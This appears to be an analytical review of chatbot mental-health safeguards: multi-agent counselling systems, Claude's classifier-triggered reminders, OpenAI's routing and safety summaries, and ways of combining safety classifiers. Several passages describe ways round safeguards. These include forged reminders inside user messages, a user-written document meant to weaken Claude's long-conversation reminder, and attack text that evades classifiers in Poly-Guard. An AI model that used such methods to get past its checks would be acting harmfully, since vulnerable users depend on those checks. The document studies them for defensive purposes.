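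Planning the reply is also faster than reviewing drafts, and the number of model calls is easier to predict. EthicMind always makes three calls. PsychēChat makes one for the emotion analysis and three for each draft (writing it, predicting reactions and checking them), or $1 + 3n$ calls for $n$ drafts. That is four calls if the first draft passes and seven if it needs one revision. PsychēChat also can't show the user any of the reply until the whole draft has passed.

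Xia and colleagues' ablation does not show that the review helps. They rebuilt the training data without the risk module, retrained the model and tested it with SAGE, a benchmark that updates a simulated user's emotion score after each reply. A conversation succeeds if the score passes 100 and fails if it drops below 10. Without the risk module, successes rose from 38 to 54 out of 100. The average on a second benchmark, ESC-Eval, also rose slightly, from 9.51 to 9.59 out of 10, although Xia and colleagues describe consistent drops on most of its measures.

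This doesn't show that the review does harm, because the complete system's results varied from run to run. In the main test it averaged 51 successes over three runs, with a standard deviation of 9.27. If the 38 in the ablation is one of those runs, the other two must have been 56 and 59, and the result without the risk module falls between 38 and 59. More importantly, neither benchmark measures safety directly, and the ablation leaves out the one automatic test that includes a risk score, so it provides little evidence about whether the risk module serves its purpose.

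The evidence for the emotion module is somewhat stronger. The two versions that included it ended with average emotion scores of 77 to 79, compared with 72 to 73 for the two without it.

### One model or several agents

PsychēChat comes in two versions. Agent Mode runs the emotion analysis, the draft, the predictions and the safety check as separate steps. LLM Mode trains one model to write out a similar chain of reasoning and then the reply in a single pass, which cuts the time per reply by 62.7%. Xia and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, for both modes on about 1,000 synthetic counselling conversations. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B.

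| Measure | Before training | One model | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion score (SAGE) | 48.7 | 69.9 | 78.0 |
| Successful conversations (SAGE) | 25.0% | 42.3% | 51.0% |
| Failed conversations (SAGE) | 30.7% | 16.3% | 11.0% |
| ESC-Eval average, out of 10 | 8.49 | 9.15 | 9.51 |
| Risk score (lower is better) | – | 0.0061 | 0.0062 |
| Empathy, rated by psychologists, 0–5 | – | 3.85 | 4.54 |
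| Professionalism, rated by psychologists, 0–5 | – | 3.33 | 4.23 |
| Safety, rated by psychologists, 0–5 | – | 4.05 | 4.41 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash played the user in SAGE. In ESC-Eval, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the conversations. SoulChat-R1, the best earlier counselling model in the comparison, had a SAGE emotion score of 70.9, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 77.0.

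The single-model version accounted for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Using several agents improved results much further for Qwen3-8B but only slightly for Qwen2.5-7B, where the emotion score rose from 69.6 to 71.8, the failure rate stayed at 15.3%, and the ESC-Eval average fell from 9.64 to 9.57. Repeating SAGE with two other simulated users gave the same order for Qwen3-8B (33.1 against 30.0 with DeepSeek-V3.2, and 86.0 against 84.4 with GPT-5.1-mini). The direction is therefore fairly consistent, though the scores depend heavily on which model plays the user.

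The two versions were almost identical on safety in the automatic test. That test measures risk by the simulated user's own negative reactions to replies, so it would miss harm that the user does not notice. The psychologists rated the agents as safer, but they rated only 50 sampled conversations and were co-authors of the paper. Xia and colleagues do not mention hiding from the psychologists which system produced each conversation.

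Agent Mode and LLM Mode also differ in more than the number of agents. Agent Mode writes a draft, checks it and can replace it. In LLM Mode, the model considers how the user might react to a general line of response, then writes the reply without checking it. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the training examples for this reasoning after seeing the final replies, under instructions not to mention their wording. LLM Mode is therefore closer to planning than to reviewing. If Agent Mode is better, the reason could be that it reviews real drafts, uses separate agents or does more computation.

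The extra computation is a serious rival explanation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several agents the same number of tokens for reasoning about questions that require several facts. They report that the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest, at which neither approach produced useful reasoning. Their theoretical argument is that messages $M$ between agents are made from the full context $C$, so they cannot contain more information about the correct answer $Y$:

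$$I(Y; C) \geq I(Y; M),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In EthicMind and PsychēChat, the model that writes the reply sees the conversation as well as the guidance, so it does not lose information in this way. But analysers that read only the conversation cannot add any information either. They can help only by making what is already there easier to use. Anian's voice signal is different, since a typed transcript does not contain it.

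Tran and Kiela assume that a single agent makes perfect use of its context, but real models get worse as the context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, work out when this makes it worth splitting a task among several agents. A fresh agent with a short context makes fewer errors, but the summary it receives leaves out some information. Splitting helps when the reduction in errors outweighs the loss of information. In their test of one model on ledger reconciliation, a chain of agents did better than a single agent at 20, 50 and 100 steps.

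PsychēChat and EthicMind gain little from this effect because their modules each reread the conversation history. SAGE conversations also last at most ten turns, so the single model never has to handle a very long one. A companion chatbot with months of conversation might benefit more from splitting if each analyser read only the part it needed.

A second check can still be useful, but Anchan and Sen point out that the benefit of repeated attempts depends on how often they fail together. EthicMind uses the same model for all three of its roles, and Xia and colleagues trained PsychēChat's emotion analyser, counsellor and safety analyser jointly. The reviewer may therefore well miss the same signs of danger as the counsellor. A reviewer built on a different model would probably share fewer of these blind spots. Developers could also update it when their rules change, without retraining the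 chatbot, which is the advantage that led Kim and colleagues to keep Canary separate.

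## Claude and ChatGPT: reminders and routing triggered by classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both use classifier results to change what Claude and ChatGPT write without blocking the reply. Anthropic adds instructions to the text that Claude reads. OpenAI has sent sensitive messages to a different model, and it gives ChatGPT short notes about earlier conversations. Neither company has described a component that writes new guidance for each conversation, as EthicMind's planner and EmoGuard's Manager do. Most of what is known about these methods comes from the companies, which publish much less detail than the research teams do.

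### Instructions added during a conversation with Claude

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a set of classifiers, each a Claude model prompted or trained to detect one kind of policy violation. Several can run at once while the conversation continues. If one detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, for example, Anthropic can apply soft gating by automatically adding instructions to the system prompt to steer the reply. Anthropic stops Claude from responding only in "a narrow set of cases".

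Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) names six reminders or warnings that Anthropic may send "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". Judging by their names, they concern images, cybersecurity, ethics, intellectual property, long conversations and, less clearly, the "system". The earlier prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, names the same six, so the list did not change between April and November 2026.

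Anthropic explains the purpose and position of only one of them, the long-conversation reminder. It goes at the end of the user's message and helps Claude keep to its instructions in long conversations. Claude should follow the reminder if it is relevant and otherwise carry on as normal. The end of the message is a sensible place for it because the model reads that part last, while the system prompt may be thousands of words back.

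None of the six names refers to self-harm or mental health. Anthropic covers these subjects with standing instructions in the system prompt, along with training and other changes to the product. In the invented example, these instructions would tell Claude not to reinforce the man's belief about his tablets, to share its concerns openly, and perhaps to suggest that he talk to a professional or someone he trusts. Claude would have them even if every classifier missed the man, because they apply to every conversation. But they contain nothing specific to him, so Claude would have to notice the books by itself.

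Anthropic also instructs Claude to avoid "safety assessment questions" when it suspects a mental health crisis, and to express concern and offer resources instead. Claude would therefore probably not ask the man whether he is thinking of suicide. Areias and colleagues' system, by contrast, has the dialogue model ask for clarification first when the signs are ambiguous.

### Reminders that can only add caution

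Users can easily fake a reminder at the end of their message, just as they can fake the notes in GuardAdvisor's template. Claude is therefore told that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen its restrictions or ask it to act against its values. If Claude applies this, a forged reminder permitting malware will have no effect. Claude should also be wary of text inside tags in a user's message, even if the text is labeled as coming from Anthropic.

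The rule also affects how reminders combine. Let $R_0$ be the set of replies that the standing instructions allow and $R_i$ the set that reminder $i$ allows. If Claude follows all of $n$ reminders, it can choose only from

$$R = R_0 \cap R_1 \cap \dots \cap R_n.$$

Adding a reminder can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A later signal cannot cancel a false alarm, as with Anian's rule of keeping the highest risk level. If a classifier misreads a security teacher's question as an attack, Anthropic cannot send a second reminder that cancels the first. It can only stop sending the warning and rely on Claude to judge that the warning was irrelevant.

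Anthropic has widened its advice about tags. In the April prompt, it told Claude to be cautious with tagged text if the text encouraged behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values. In the Opus 5 prompt, it tells Claude to be generally cautious with tagged text, "especially" in that case. The new wording should help Claude catch more forgeries, but it could also lead Claude to distrust some genuine reminders, since they arrive in the same place.

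### Separate texts instead of a summary

Neither prompt mentions merging or ranking the reminders, so if two classifiers fire on the same message, Claude presumably receives two texts. The reminders also seem to be fixed texts that Anthropic wrote in advance, although only fragments are public.

Fixed texts are predictable. Six reminders that are each on or off have $2^6 = 64$ combinations. Anthropic could test each reminder alone and every pair in 21 runs of an evaluation, or test all 64 combinations. A language model that writes new guidance each time, like the aggregator in *AutoRAS*, can produce far more texts than anyone could test. Separate reminders also avoid an extra model call and the risk that an aggregator leaves out one classifier's warning while summarising the others.

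Fixed texts are also easy to audit in principle, but outsiders can check only part of what Claude reads. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, for each current model the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions for other chats. The published prompts name the six reminders but do not include their wording.

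Even partial publication is useful. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the published prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. According to an automatic summary of the differences, Anthropic had dropped rules against encouraging dependence, such as one against inviting users to keep talking. Willison also found that Fable 5.1 could describe detailed rules for ending abusive conversations, although its published prompt has none. When he asked where they came from, the model answered that Anthropic adds further blocks of instructions for particular features. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but the rules must have come from outside the published prompt.

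The main disadvantage of a fixed text, such as a standard ethics reminder, is that it cannot refer to what the user wrote, whereas GuardAdvisor's explanations can. Fixed texts may also repeat one another, and Claude has to decide which matters most. The Opus 5 prompt sets one general priority, putting the wellbeing of a person in distress before completing the task, but it does not rank the six reminders.

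### The long-conversation reminder and Claude's tone

The long-conversation reminder drew complaints in 2025. Fitzgerald, in *The Long Conversation Problem*, quotes passages that he saw in Claude's displayed reasoning. They instruct Claude to:

- never begin a reply by praising the user's question or idea
- evaluate theories and claims critically instead of automatically agreeing
- avoid reinforcing beliefs that may be symptoms of mania, psychosis or detachment from reality
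- give honest feedback even if it is not what the person hopes to hear

Fitzgerald complains that the reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a hostile critic partway through a conversation. He quotes another user who found that every long conversation became a discussion of how annoying the reminders were. The reminder appeared several times while Fitzgerald was working on his article, including just after he and Claude had discussed the harm it does.

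Codependent AI, a blog by users of companion chatbots, reports that one of its founders was in a vulnerable state when she talked to a companion character running on Claude at 3 a.m. one night in September 2025. Claude dropped the character, treated her attachment to it as a possible delusion and suggested professional help. She blames the reminder, but Claude's standing instructions or training could have led to a similar reply.

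These accounts show that some users noticed the change and disliked it. They cannot show how common this was, or support Fitzgerald's claim that the reminder traumatises people, because neither source counts cases or compares replies with and without the reminder. A complaint also doesn't establish that the reminder was wrong. Someone who has slowly developed a delusion over a long conversation is one of the people the reminder is meant to protect, and would probably resent being challenged. Anthropic does not appear to have published a test of whether the reminder protects such people.

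Much of the problem seems to be that the tone changes suddenly. A user who has received praise for two hours will notice when it stops, but might not mind a chatbot that had been measured from the start. The standing prompts for Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both contain a passage about mania, psychosis and detachment from reality much like the one Fitzgerald quotes. An instruction that applies from the first message does not cause a break in tone, but Claude may follow it less reliably as the conversation grows, which is the problem the reminder was supposed to solve.

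Anthropic may have softened the reminder. Codependent AI reports that it did so after a petition in late 2025, but this is second-hand, and nothing in Anthropic's published prompts confirms it. Changes to the standing instructions are better documented. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to validate a person's emotions without validating false beliefs, and not to recount or audit the conversation when it raises a concern about someone's mental health. Neither instruction is in the April prompt. Both would address the kind of reply that users complained about, though Anthropic does not give its reasons.

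Codependent AI also recommends weakening the reminder with a document that Claude reads at the start of every session. In it, users explain their relationship with the character and state that they have consented to it and are not in crisis. When the reminder arrives, Claude already has reasons to consider it irrelevant. This could work because Anthropic tells Claude to follow the reminder only where it applies, which lets users argue that it doesn't. The document may help a user who gets the reminder by mistake, but a person with a firm delusion could write an equally confident one.

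Fitzgerald's main recommendation is to hide such safeguards from users. Anthropic tried invisible safeguards when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then apologised. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, so they must be robust. It said invisible ones could be aimed more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly with few false alarms. It concluded that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why. Hiding the long-conversation reminder would also have removed the only explanation for the change of tone without preventing the change.

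### Sending a sensitive message to another model

By contrast, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models spend longer working through the context before they answer. OpenAI had found in its own tests that they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

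If $s$ is the classifier's score, $\tau$ the threshold, $f$ the model the user chose and $g$ the reasoning model, routing can be written as

$$y = g(x) \ \text{ if } s > \tau, \quad y = f(x) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

This has the same form as a hard gate, except that a second model replaces the fixed reply. It also needs no guidance $m$, which avoids the risk that the guidance is badly worded or that the dialogue model ignores it. However, OpenAI does not describe passing the classifier's finding to the reasoning model. If OpenAI does not pass on the finding, the reasoning model has to infer why the conversation is sensitive.

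Later that month OpenAI began testing the system, and users of GPT-4o, an older model, noticed. Willison (2025) reprints a statement in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged their "strong reactions". Turley explained that the system decides message by message, that each switch is temporary, and that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask. As with Claude's reminder, the replies suddenly differed from what users had got used to. The GPT-4o users had also chosen their model themselves, and they had to ask to find out that it had changed.

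Routing each message separately keeps the interruption short, but it can end the extra care too early. If a distressed user next asks for a film recommendation, the usual model may answer, just as Anian might return to free replies after an apology. The usual model can still read the earlier messages, but it may handle them less carefully than the reasoning model would.

Anthropic also uses routing, but it does so to limit misuse, and it routes queries to a less capable model. Claude Opus 5 answers some queries sent to Claude Fable 5 on subjects such as cybersecurity, because its answers would be less useful for an attack. Anthropic reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affects harmless requests. It explains the switch in Opus 5's system prompt so that the model can answer confused users.

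### Why false alarms matter less with routing

Messages that indicate serious danger are rare, so even a good classifier will raise many false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If $p$ is this share, $c$ the share of such messages that a classifier catches and $h$ the share of other messages that it wrongly flags, the proportion of its alarms that are correct is

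$$\frac{cp}{cp + h(1-p)}.$$

OpenAI does not publish $c$ or $h$. With invented values of 90% and 1%, about 4% of alarms would be correct. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases.

If every alarm triggered a fixed text with crisis hotline numbers, as in Anian, about 96% of the people who received it in this example would not have needed it. With routing, they get an answer from a capable model, perhaps after a longer wait. This is a strong reason to prefer routing for a general-purpose chatbot.

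OpenAI's September announcement also included notifying parents who had linked their account to their teenager's when the system detected signs of acute distress. A false alarm is much more serious here than in routing, because it could damage the teenager's trust in both the chatbot and the parent. A threshold low enough for routing is probably too low for notifying parents.

### OpenAI's figures for its updated model

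OpenAI has published several figures about sensitive conversations, but none isolates the effect of routing. The table shows its results for an updated GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, a few days after Turley's statement. The second column gives the share of responses that met OpenAI's standards in an automated test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations per area. The third gives the reduction in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians.

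| Area | Previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 | Fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 27% → 92% | 39% (677 responses) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% (630 responses) |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 97% | 42% (507 responses) |

The gains on the automated evaluations are very large, but OpenAI wrote the standards, used them to teach the model and then graded it on them. The clinicians' ratings are a better check, although clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, as it would be if each clinician called half the responses desirable at random, those rates correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

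OpenAI also estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% less common in real conversations about psychosis and mania, and about 80% less common in those involving emotional reliance. Its estimate for suicide and self-harm is also 65%, but that reflects both the improved model and the "additional safeguards" OpenAI had introduced. Routing may have contributed to that reduction, but it is impossible to tell how much. Routing can also add less now that the default model handles these messages better.

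It is unclear whether OpenAI still switches models in this way. Its May 2026 account of sensitive conversations is about training the model to use context and does not mention routing.

### Notes carried from one conversation to the next

Suppose the man in the invented example tells ChatGPT on Monday that he has stopped taking his tablets because they are poisoning him. On Thursday he opens a new conversation and asks which charities collect books. The second request would not trigger a classifier, and a reasoning model that saw only that message would have no more evidence of a problem than any other model.

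OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter when risk appears only across conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern and separates them from ChatGPT's ordinary memory of a user's preferences. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the notes, for instance by calming the situation or withholding dangerous details.

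The notes are closer to written findings than to guidance, since they leave the dialogue model to decide how to respond. Anthropic also summarises conversations to find patterns that can't be seen in any single exchange. It describes using these summaries to monitor accounts for misuse, such as influence operations, and not to shape Claude's replies.

The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Monday's message mentions none of these directly, so ChatGPT would have the information about the tablets on Thursday only if the first model had classified stopping a medicine as a warning sign. The system could miss an emergency that looks purely medical.

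OpenAI tested the updates on conversations written to resemble high-risk situations:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerging within one long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Risk emerging across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

The figures refer to how often the model gave the intended safe response, but OpenAI does not publish the rates before and after. If the figures are relative improvements, a rise of 50% could mean a change from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and the earlier rate $b$ was at most 67%, because $1.5\,b \leq 1$. If they are percentage points, the earlier rate was at most 50%. Either way, the earlier version failed in at least a third of the long conversations about suicide and self-harm, which OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty.

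Only the second row is evidence about notes passed between conversations, and even there the improvement may come partly from training. OpenAI compared replies with and without the notes in everyday chats and found that users had no meaningful preference, which suggests that the notes do little harm when nothing is wrong. The same comparison on high-risk conversations would have shown how much the notes themselves help.

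In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI does not explain who or what gave the scores. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the notes scored 4 and the rest 5, which would be reassuring. It could also mean that one in six scored 1 and the rest 5, in which case a substantial minority of notes were badly wrong. A false note that a user had threatened someone could affect replies in later conversations, and OpenAI does not explain whether users can see or correct their notes.

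## When analysers disagree

Analysers can disagree in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. Two analysers can judge the same risk differently, as when one treats a message as a suicide threat and another treats it as a joke. At most one is right, so a vote or more evidence can help. Two analysers can also detect different risks that call for different replies. Both may be right, so voting makes no sense, and the system has to decide which risk the reply should address first. Finally, two pieces of advice can be impossible to follow together. For example, a chatbot could not follow both Anthropic's instruction to avoid safety assessment questions and Areias and colleagues' instruction to ask for clarification.

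### A list of aims and an order of aims

The signals in the invented example compete in the second of these ways. The calm mood (0.80) suggests affirming that the man feels better, and the possible false belief (0.55) suggests questioning his claim about poison. The stopped medicine (0.70) and the self-harm risk (0.35) suggest asking about his safety first. An aggregator could simply list these aims:

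> The user feels calm, so affirm this. He may hold a false belief about his tablets, so question it gently. He has stopped a prescribed medicine, so ask about it. He may be at some risk of self-harm, so check that he is safe.

Each sentence is reasonable, but the dialogue model could begin by congratulating the man on feeling better, which would encourage him to stay off his tablets. It could also begin by arguing about the poison, and he might leave before it asked about the books. Guidance that puts the aims in order makes both mistakes less likely:

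> First ask him, kindly and directly, whether he is thinking about suicide, and mention the books as your reason for asking. Then ask which tablets he stopped and when, and urge him to speak to his doctor or pharmacist today. You can acknowledge that he feels calm, but do not suggest that stopping was a good idea. Do not agree that the tablets are poisonous, and do not argue about it in this reply.

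The ordered version postpones one aim, discussing his belief. The scores alone can't produce this order. Sorting by score would put the calm mood first and self-harm last, because a score reflects how likely something is, not how serious it would be.

The stakes also affect the threshold. Let $p$ be the probability of a risk, and suppose that missing it is $L$ times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on the signal is then worthwhile if $pL > 1 - p$, which means

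$$p > \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

The threshold of 0.50 in the example is right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad ($L = 1$). If missing a suicide risk is 20 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, the threshold should be about 0.05, and the man's score of 0.35 is well above it. This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which a developer would have to check.

### Counting votes about one risk

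Numbers are more useful when several analysers look for the same risk. Suppose three of them each catch 90% of risky messages and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones, and that their errors are independent. If $c$ is the rate at which one analyser flags a message, then

$$P(\text{at least one flags}) = 1-(1-c)^3, \qquad P(\text{a majority flags}) = 3c^2(1-c) + c^3.$$

Setting $c$ to 0.90 gives the share of risky messages that each rule catches, and setting it to 0.05 gives the share of harmless ones that it flags. The last column is based on an assumed 10,000 messages, 100 of them risky.

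| Rule | Risky messages caught | Harmless messages flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One analyser alone | 90% | 5% | 495 |
| Any of the three | 99.9% | 14.3% | 1,412 |
| Majority | 97.2% | 0.7% | 72 |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.01% | 1 |

The majority rule catches more risky messages than a single analyser and raises fewer false alarms. Flagging a message when any one of the three analysers flags it, which is close to Anian's rule of keeping the highest risk level, catches 2.7 more risky messages than the majority rule but adds 1,340 false alarms, or about 500 for each extra catch. That is a lot for a hard gate, but it could be acceptable at a soft gate for a risk like suicide.

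### Errors that language models share

If the three analysers always made the same errors, every rule in the table would give the same result as one analyser alone. Real analysers fall somewhere between this case and fully independent errors. As a simple model, suppose the three give identical results on a share $\rho$ of messages and act independently on the rest, which makes $\rho$ the correlation between any two analysers' errors. With $\rho = 0.4$, the majority rule catches 94.3% of risky messages and raises 241 false alarms, compared with 72 if errors were independent. Flagging a message when any one analyser does catches 95.9% and raises 1,045 false alarms. The remaining 4.1% of risky messages are missed by all three analysers, about 40 times the share with independent errors.

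A correlation of 0.4 is realistic for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Dividing the number of judges $n$ by $1+(n-1)\rho$, the same correction as for EmoGuard's repeated conversations, gives the equivalent number of independent judges, which was only 2.18 for this panel. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones.

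Using different models only partly prevents shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges checked labels for online shops, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes but did better than any of its members. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

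A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best voter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Shared errors may be more or less common among safety analysers, so a developer should measure how strongly the analysers' errors correlate on their own messages before paying for a second and third analyser.

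### How a majority silences a specialist

Voting fails badly when the analysers look for different risks. Suppose one analyser looks for self-harm and catches 90% of cases, while the other two look for abuse and fraud. On a message about self-harm, those two should stay silent, so they flag it only at their false-alarm rate of 5%. The chance that at least two of the three flag it is

$$0.9\,(1 - 0.95^2) + 0.1 \times 0.05^2 = 0.088.$$

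The majority rule reduces self-harm detection from 90% to 8.8%, because it counts it as evidence against self-harm when the abuse and fraud analysers don't flag anything. Flagging when any one of the three analysers does would catch 91%.

General-purpose safety classifiers can be specialists in practice too. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that their performance varies substantially between categories of risk, and that they tend to have fewer false alarms but more misses. If most analysers in a system are bad at detecting self-harm, a majority vote will be too. A sensible design takes votes on each risk only among the analysers that are good at detecting it, then lets any detected risk influence the guidance.

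### AEGIS: learning which analyser to trust

Instead of counting each vote equally, a system can learn from feedback which analyser to trust. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*, proposed this for three safety classifiers, which they call experts. Each expert $i$ starts with a weight $w_i = 1$. For each message, the system picks one expert at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and uses that expert's verdict alone. When feedback arrives, the system reduces the weight of every expert according to its loss $\ell_i$:

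$$P(\text{pick } i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta \ell_i}.$$

The team set the learning rate $\eta$ to 0.05. If each mistake counts as a loss of 1, an expert that has made 14 more mistakes than another has about half the other's weight.

A theorem guarantees that, over a long run of messages, the method's average loss approaches that of the best single expert, and the test showed the same. The method is not designed to do better than its best expert, whereas a vote sometimes can. The feedback in the test came from GPT-4, so the weighting favoured experts that agreed with it. On a separate set of 100 dangerous prompts, GPT-4 was right about 89%, while the three experts were right about 97% to 100%.

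Two of the experts differed in policy more than in how they read the evidence. Ghosh and colleagues trained both from the same model on the same data, which included a "Needs Caution" category for ambiguous messages. One version treated these messages as unsafe and the other treated them as safe. The stricter version had the higher F1 on the team's own test (0.85 against 0.76), while the lenient version did better on OpenAI's test set (0.77 against 0.68). Feedback can teach a system which policy a reviewer prefers, but someone still has to decide whether an ambiguous message, like the one about the tablets, should count as a risk.

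AEGIS also keeps one weight per expert rather than one for each kind of risk. An expert that is excellent on self-harm but mediocre on hate speech would lose influence over all messages, because hate speech is far more common (the AEGIS dataset had 2,016 labels for hate and 190 for suicide and self-harm).

Later evidence was less favourable to the stricter AEGIS expert. *Poly-Guard* selected unsafe examples that all five classifiers in a test had caught, then added text designed to evade the classifiers. On average, these attacks defeated the stricter expert more than 60% of the time, so unanimous agreement on the original examples was little protection against attack.

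### R²-Guard: rules that link risks

A developer can instead write down how risks are related. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, use rules such as "self-harm instructions imply self-harm" and "self-harm implies unsafe", each with a weight. The system considers every possible combination of true and false for the risks. If $p_i$ is the score for risk $i$, and $\mu_i$ is 1 when that risk is true in combination $\mu$ and 0 when it is false, the combination has the value

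$$F(\mu) = \prod_i \big(p_i\mu_i + (1-p_i)(1-\mu_i)\big) \times \exp\Big(\sum_j w_j\, \mathbf{1}[\mu \text{ satisfies rule } j]\Big).$$

The product measures how well the combination fits the scores, and the exponential is larger when the combination satisfies the rules. The probability of a risk is the total value of the combinations in which that risk is present, divided by the total value of all combinations.

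Suppose a developer added the rule "stopped medicine implies self-harm risk" with a weight of 2. Using only those two scores from the invented example gives:

| Stopped medicine | Self-harm risk | Fit to the scores | Rule satisfied | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.245 | Yes | 1.810 |
| True | False | 0.455 | No | 0.455 |
| False | True | 0.105 | Yes | 0.776 |
| False | False | 0.195 | Yes | 1.441 |

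The probability of self-harm risk rises from 0.35 to $(1.810 + 0.776)/4.482 = 0.58$, which is above the threshold. But the same rule lowers the probability that he has stopped his medicine from 0.70 to 0.51, because the low self-harm score now counts as evidence that he hasn't. That is absurd, because he has said himself that he stopped. The rule is also false for most people who stop a medicine, and a developer would have to choose its weight carefully.

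Kang and Li's results suggest that links between risks are useful. They compared R²-Guard, which uses these links, with a method that takes the highest score from the same classifiers. Across six datasets, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.869 for R²-Guard and 0.816 for the highest-score method. This measures how well scores separate risky from harmless messages, with 1 being perfect. Under jailbreak attacks, R²-Guard flagged 98.7% of dangerous prompts, and the highest-score method flagged 74.7%. But that test contained no harmless prompts, so a system that raised every score would also have done well.

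The main drawback is that people have to write the rules. The number of combinations also doubles with each added risk. Kang and Li reduced the computing time to 6% of the original by grouping closely related risks and reasoning about one group at a time. Grouping works less well for someone like the man with the tablets, whose danger comes from a combination of a belief, a medicine and a possible plan.

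A newer classifier might make such rules unnecessary. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that a small single-pass classifier performed about as well as a far larger model that writes out its reasoning first. The comparison did not include weighted rules like R²-Guard's, but the result is a reason to try one good recent classifier before building a system of rules.

### Majorities that contradict one another

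Voting has another flaw when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Suppose three analysers each decide whether a danger is serious, whether it is current, and whether the chatbot should ask about safety now. All three follow the rule that the chatbot should ask if and only if the danger is both serious and current.

| | Serious? | Current? | Ask now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
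| Analyser B | Yes | No | No |
| Analyser C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each analyser's own answers are consistent, but an aggregator that reported the majority answer to each question would produce inconsistent guidance: the danger is serious and current, but the dialogue model should not ask about safety.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, discuss the same pattern among three judges who must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and therefore whether the defendant is liable. They proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Take at least two people and a set of questions that includes $P$, $Q$, "$P$ and $Q$" and its negation. No method can guarantee complete and consistent collective answers, including everything those answers imply, if it also meets three conditions:

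- It accepts any combination of individual answers, as long as each person's own answers are complete and consistent.
- It treats everyone alike.
- It treats every question alike, so that the collective answer to a question depends only on the individual answers to it, and in the same way for each question.

The theorem is about yes-or-no answers, but replacing them with scores does not remove the problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) notes that averages and medians can also give inconsistent results on linked questions. Suppose analysers A, B and C gave "serious" scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, "current" scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, and "both" scores of 0.81, 0.09 and 0.09. The medians would be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.09, which are inconsistent because if two things each have a probability of 0.9, the probability of both is at least 0.8.

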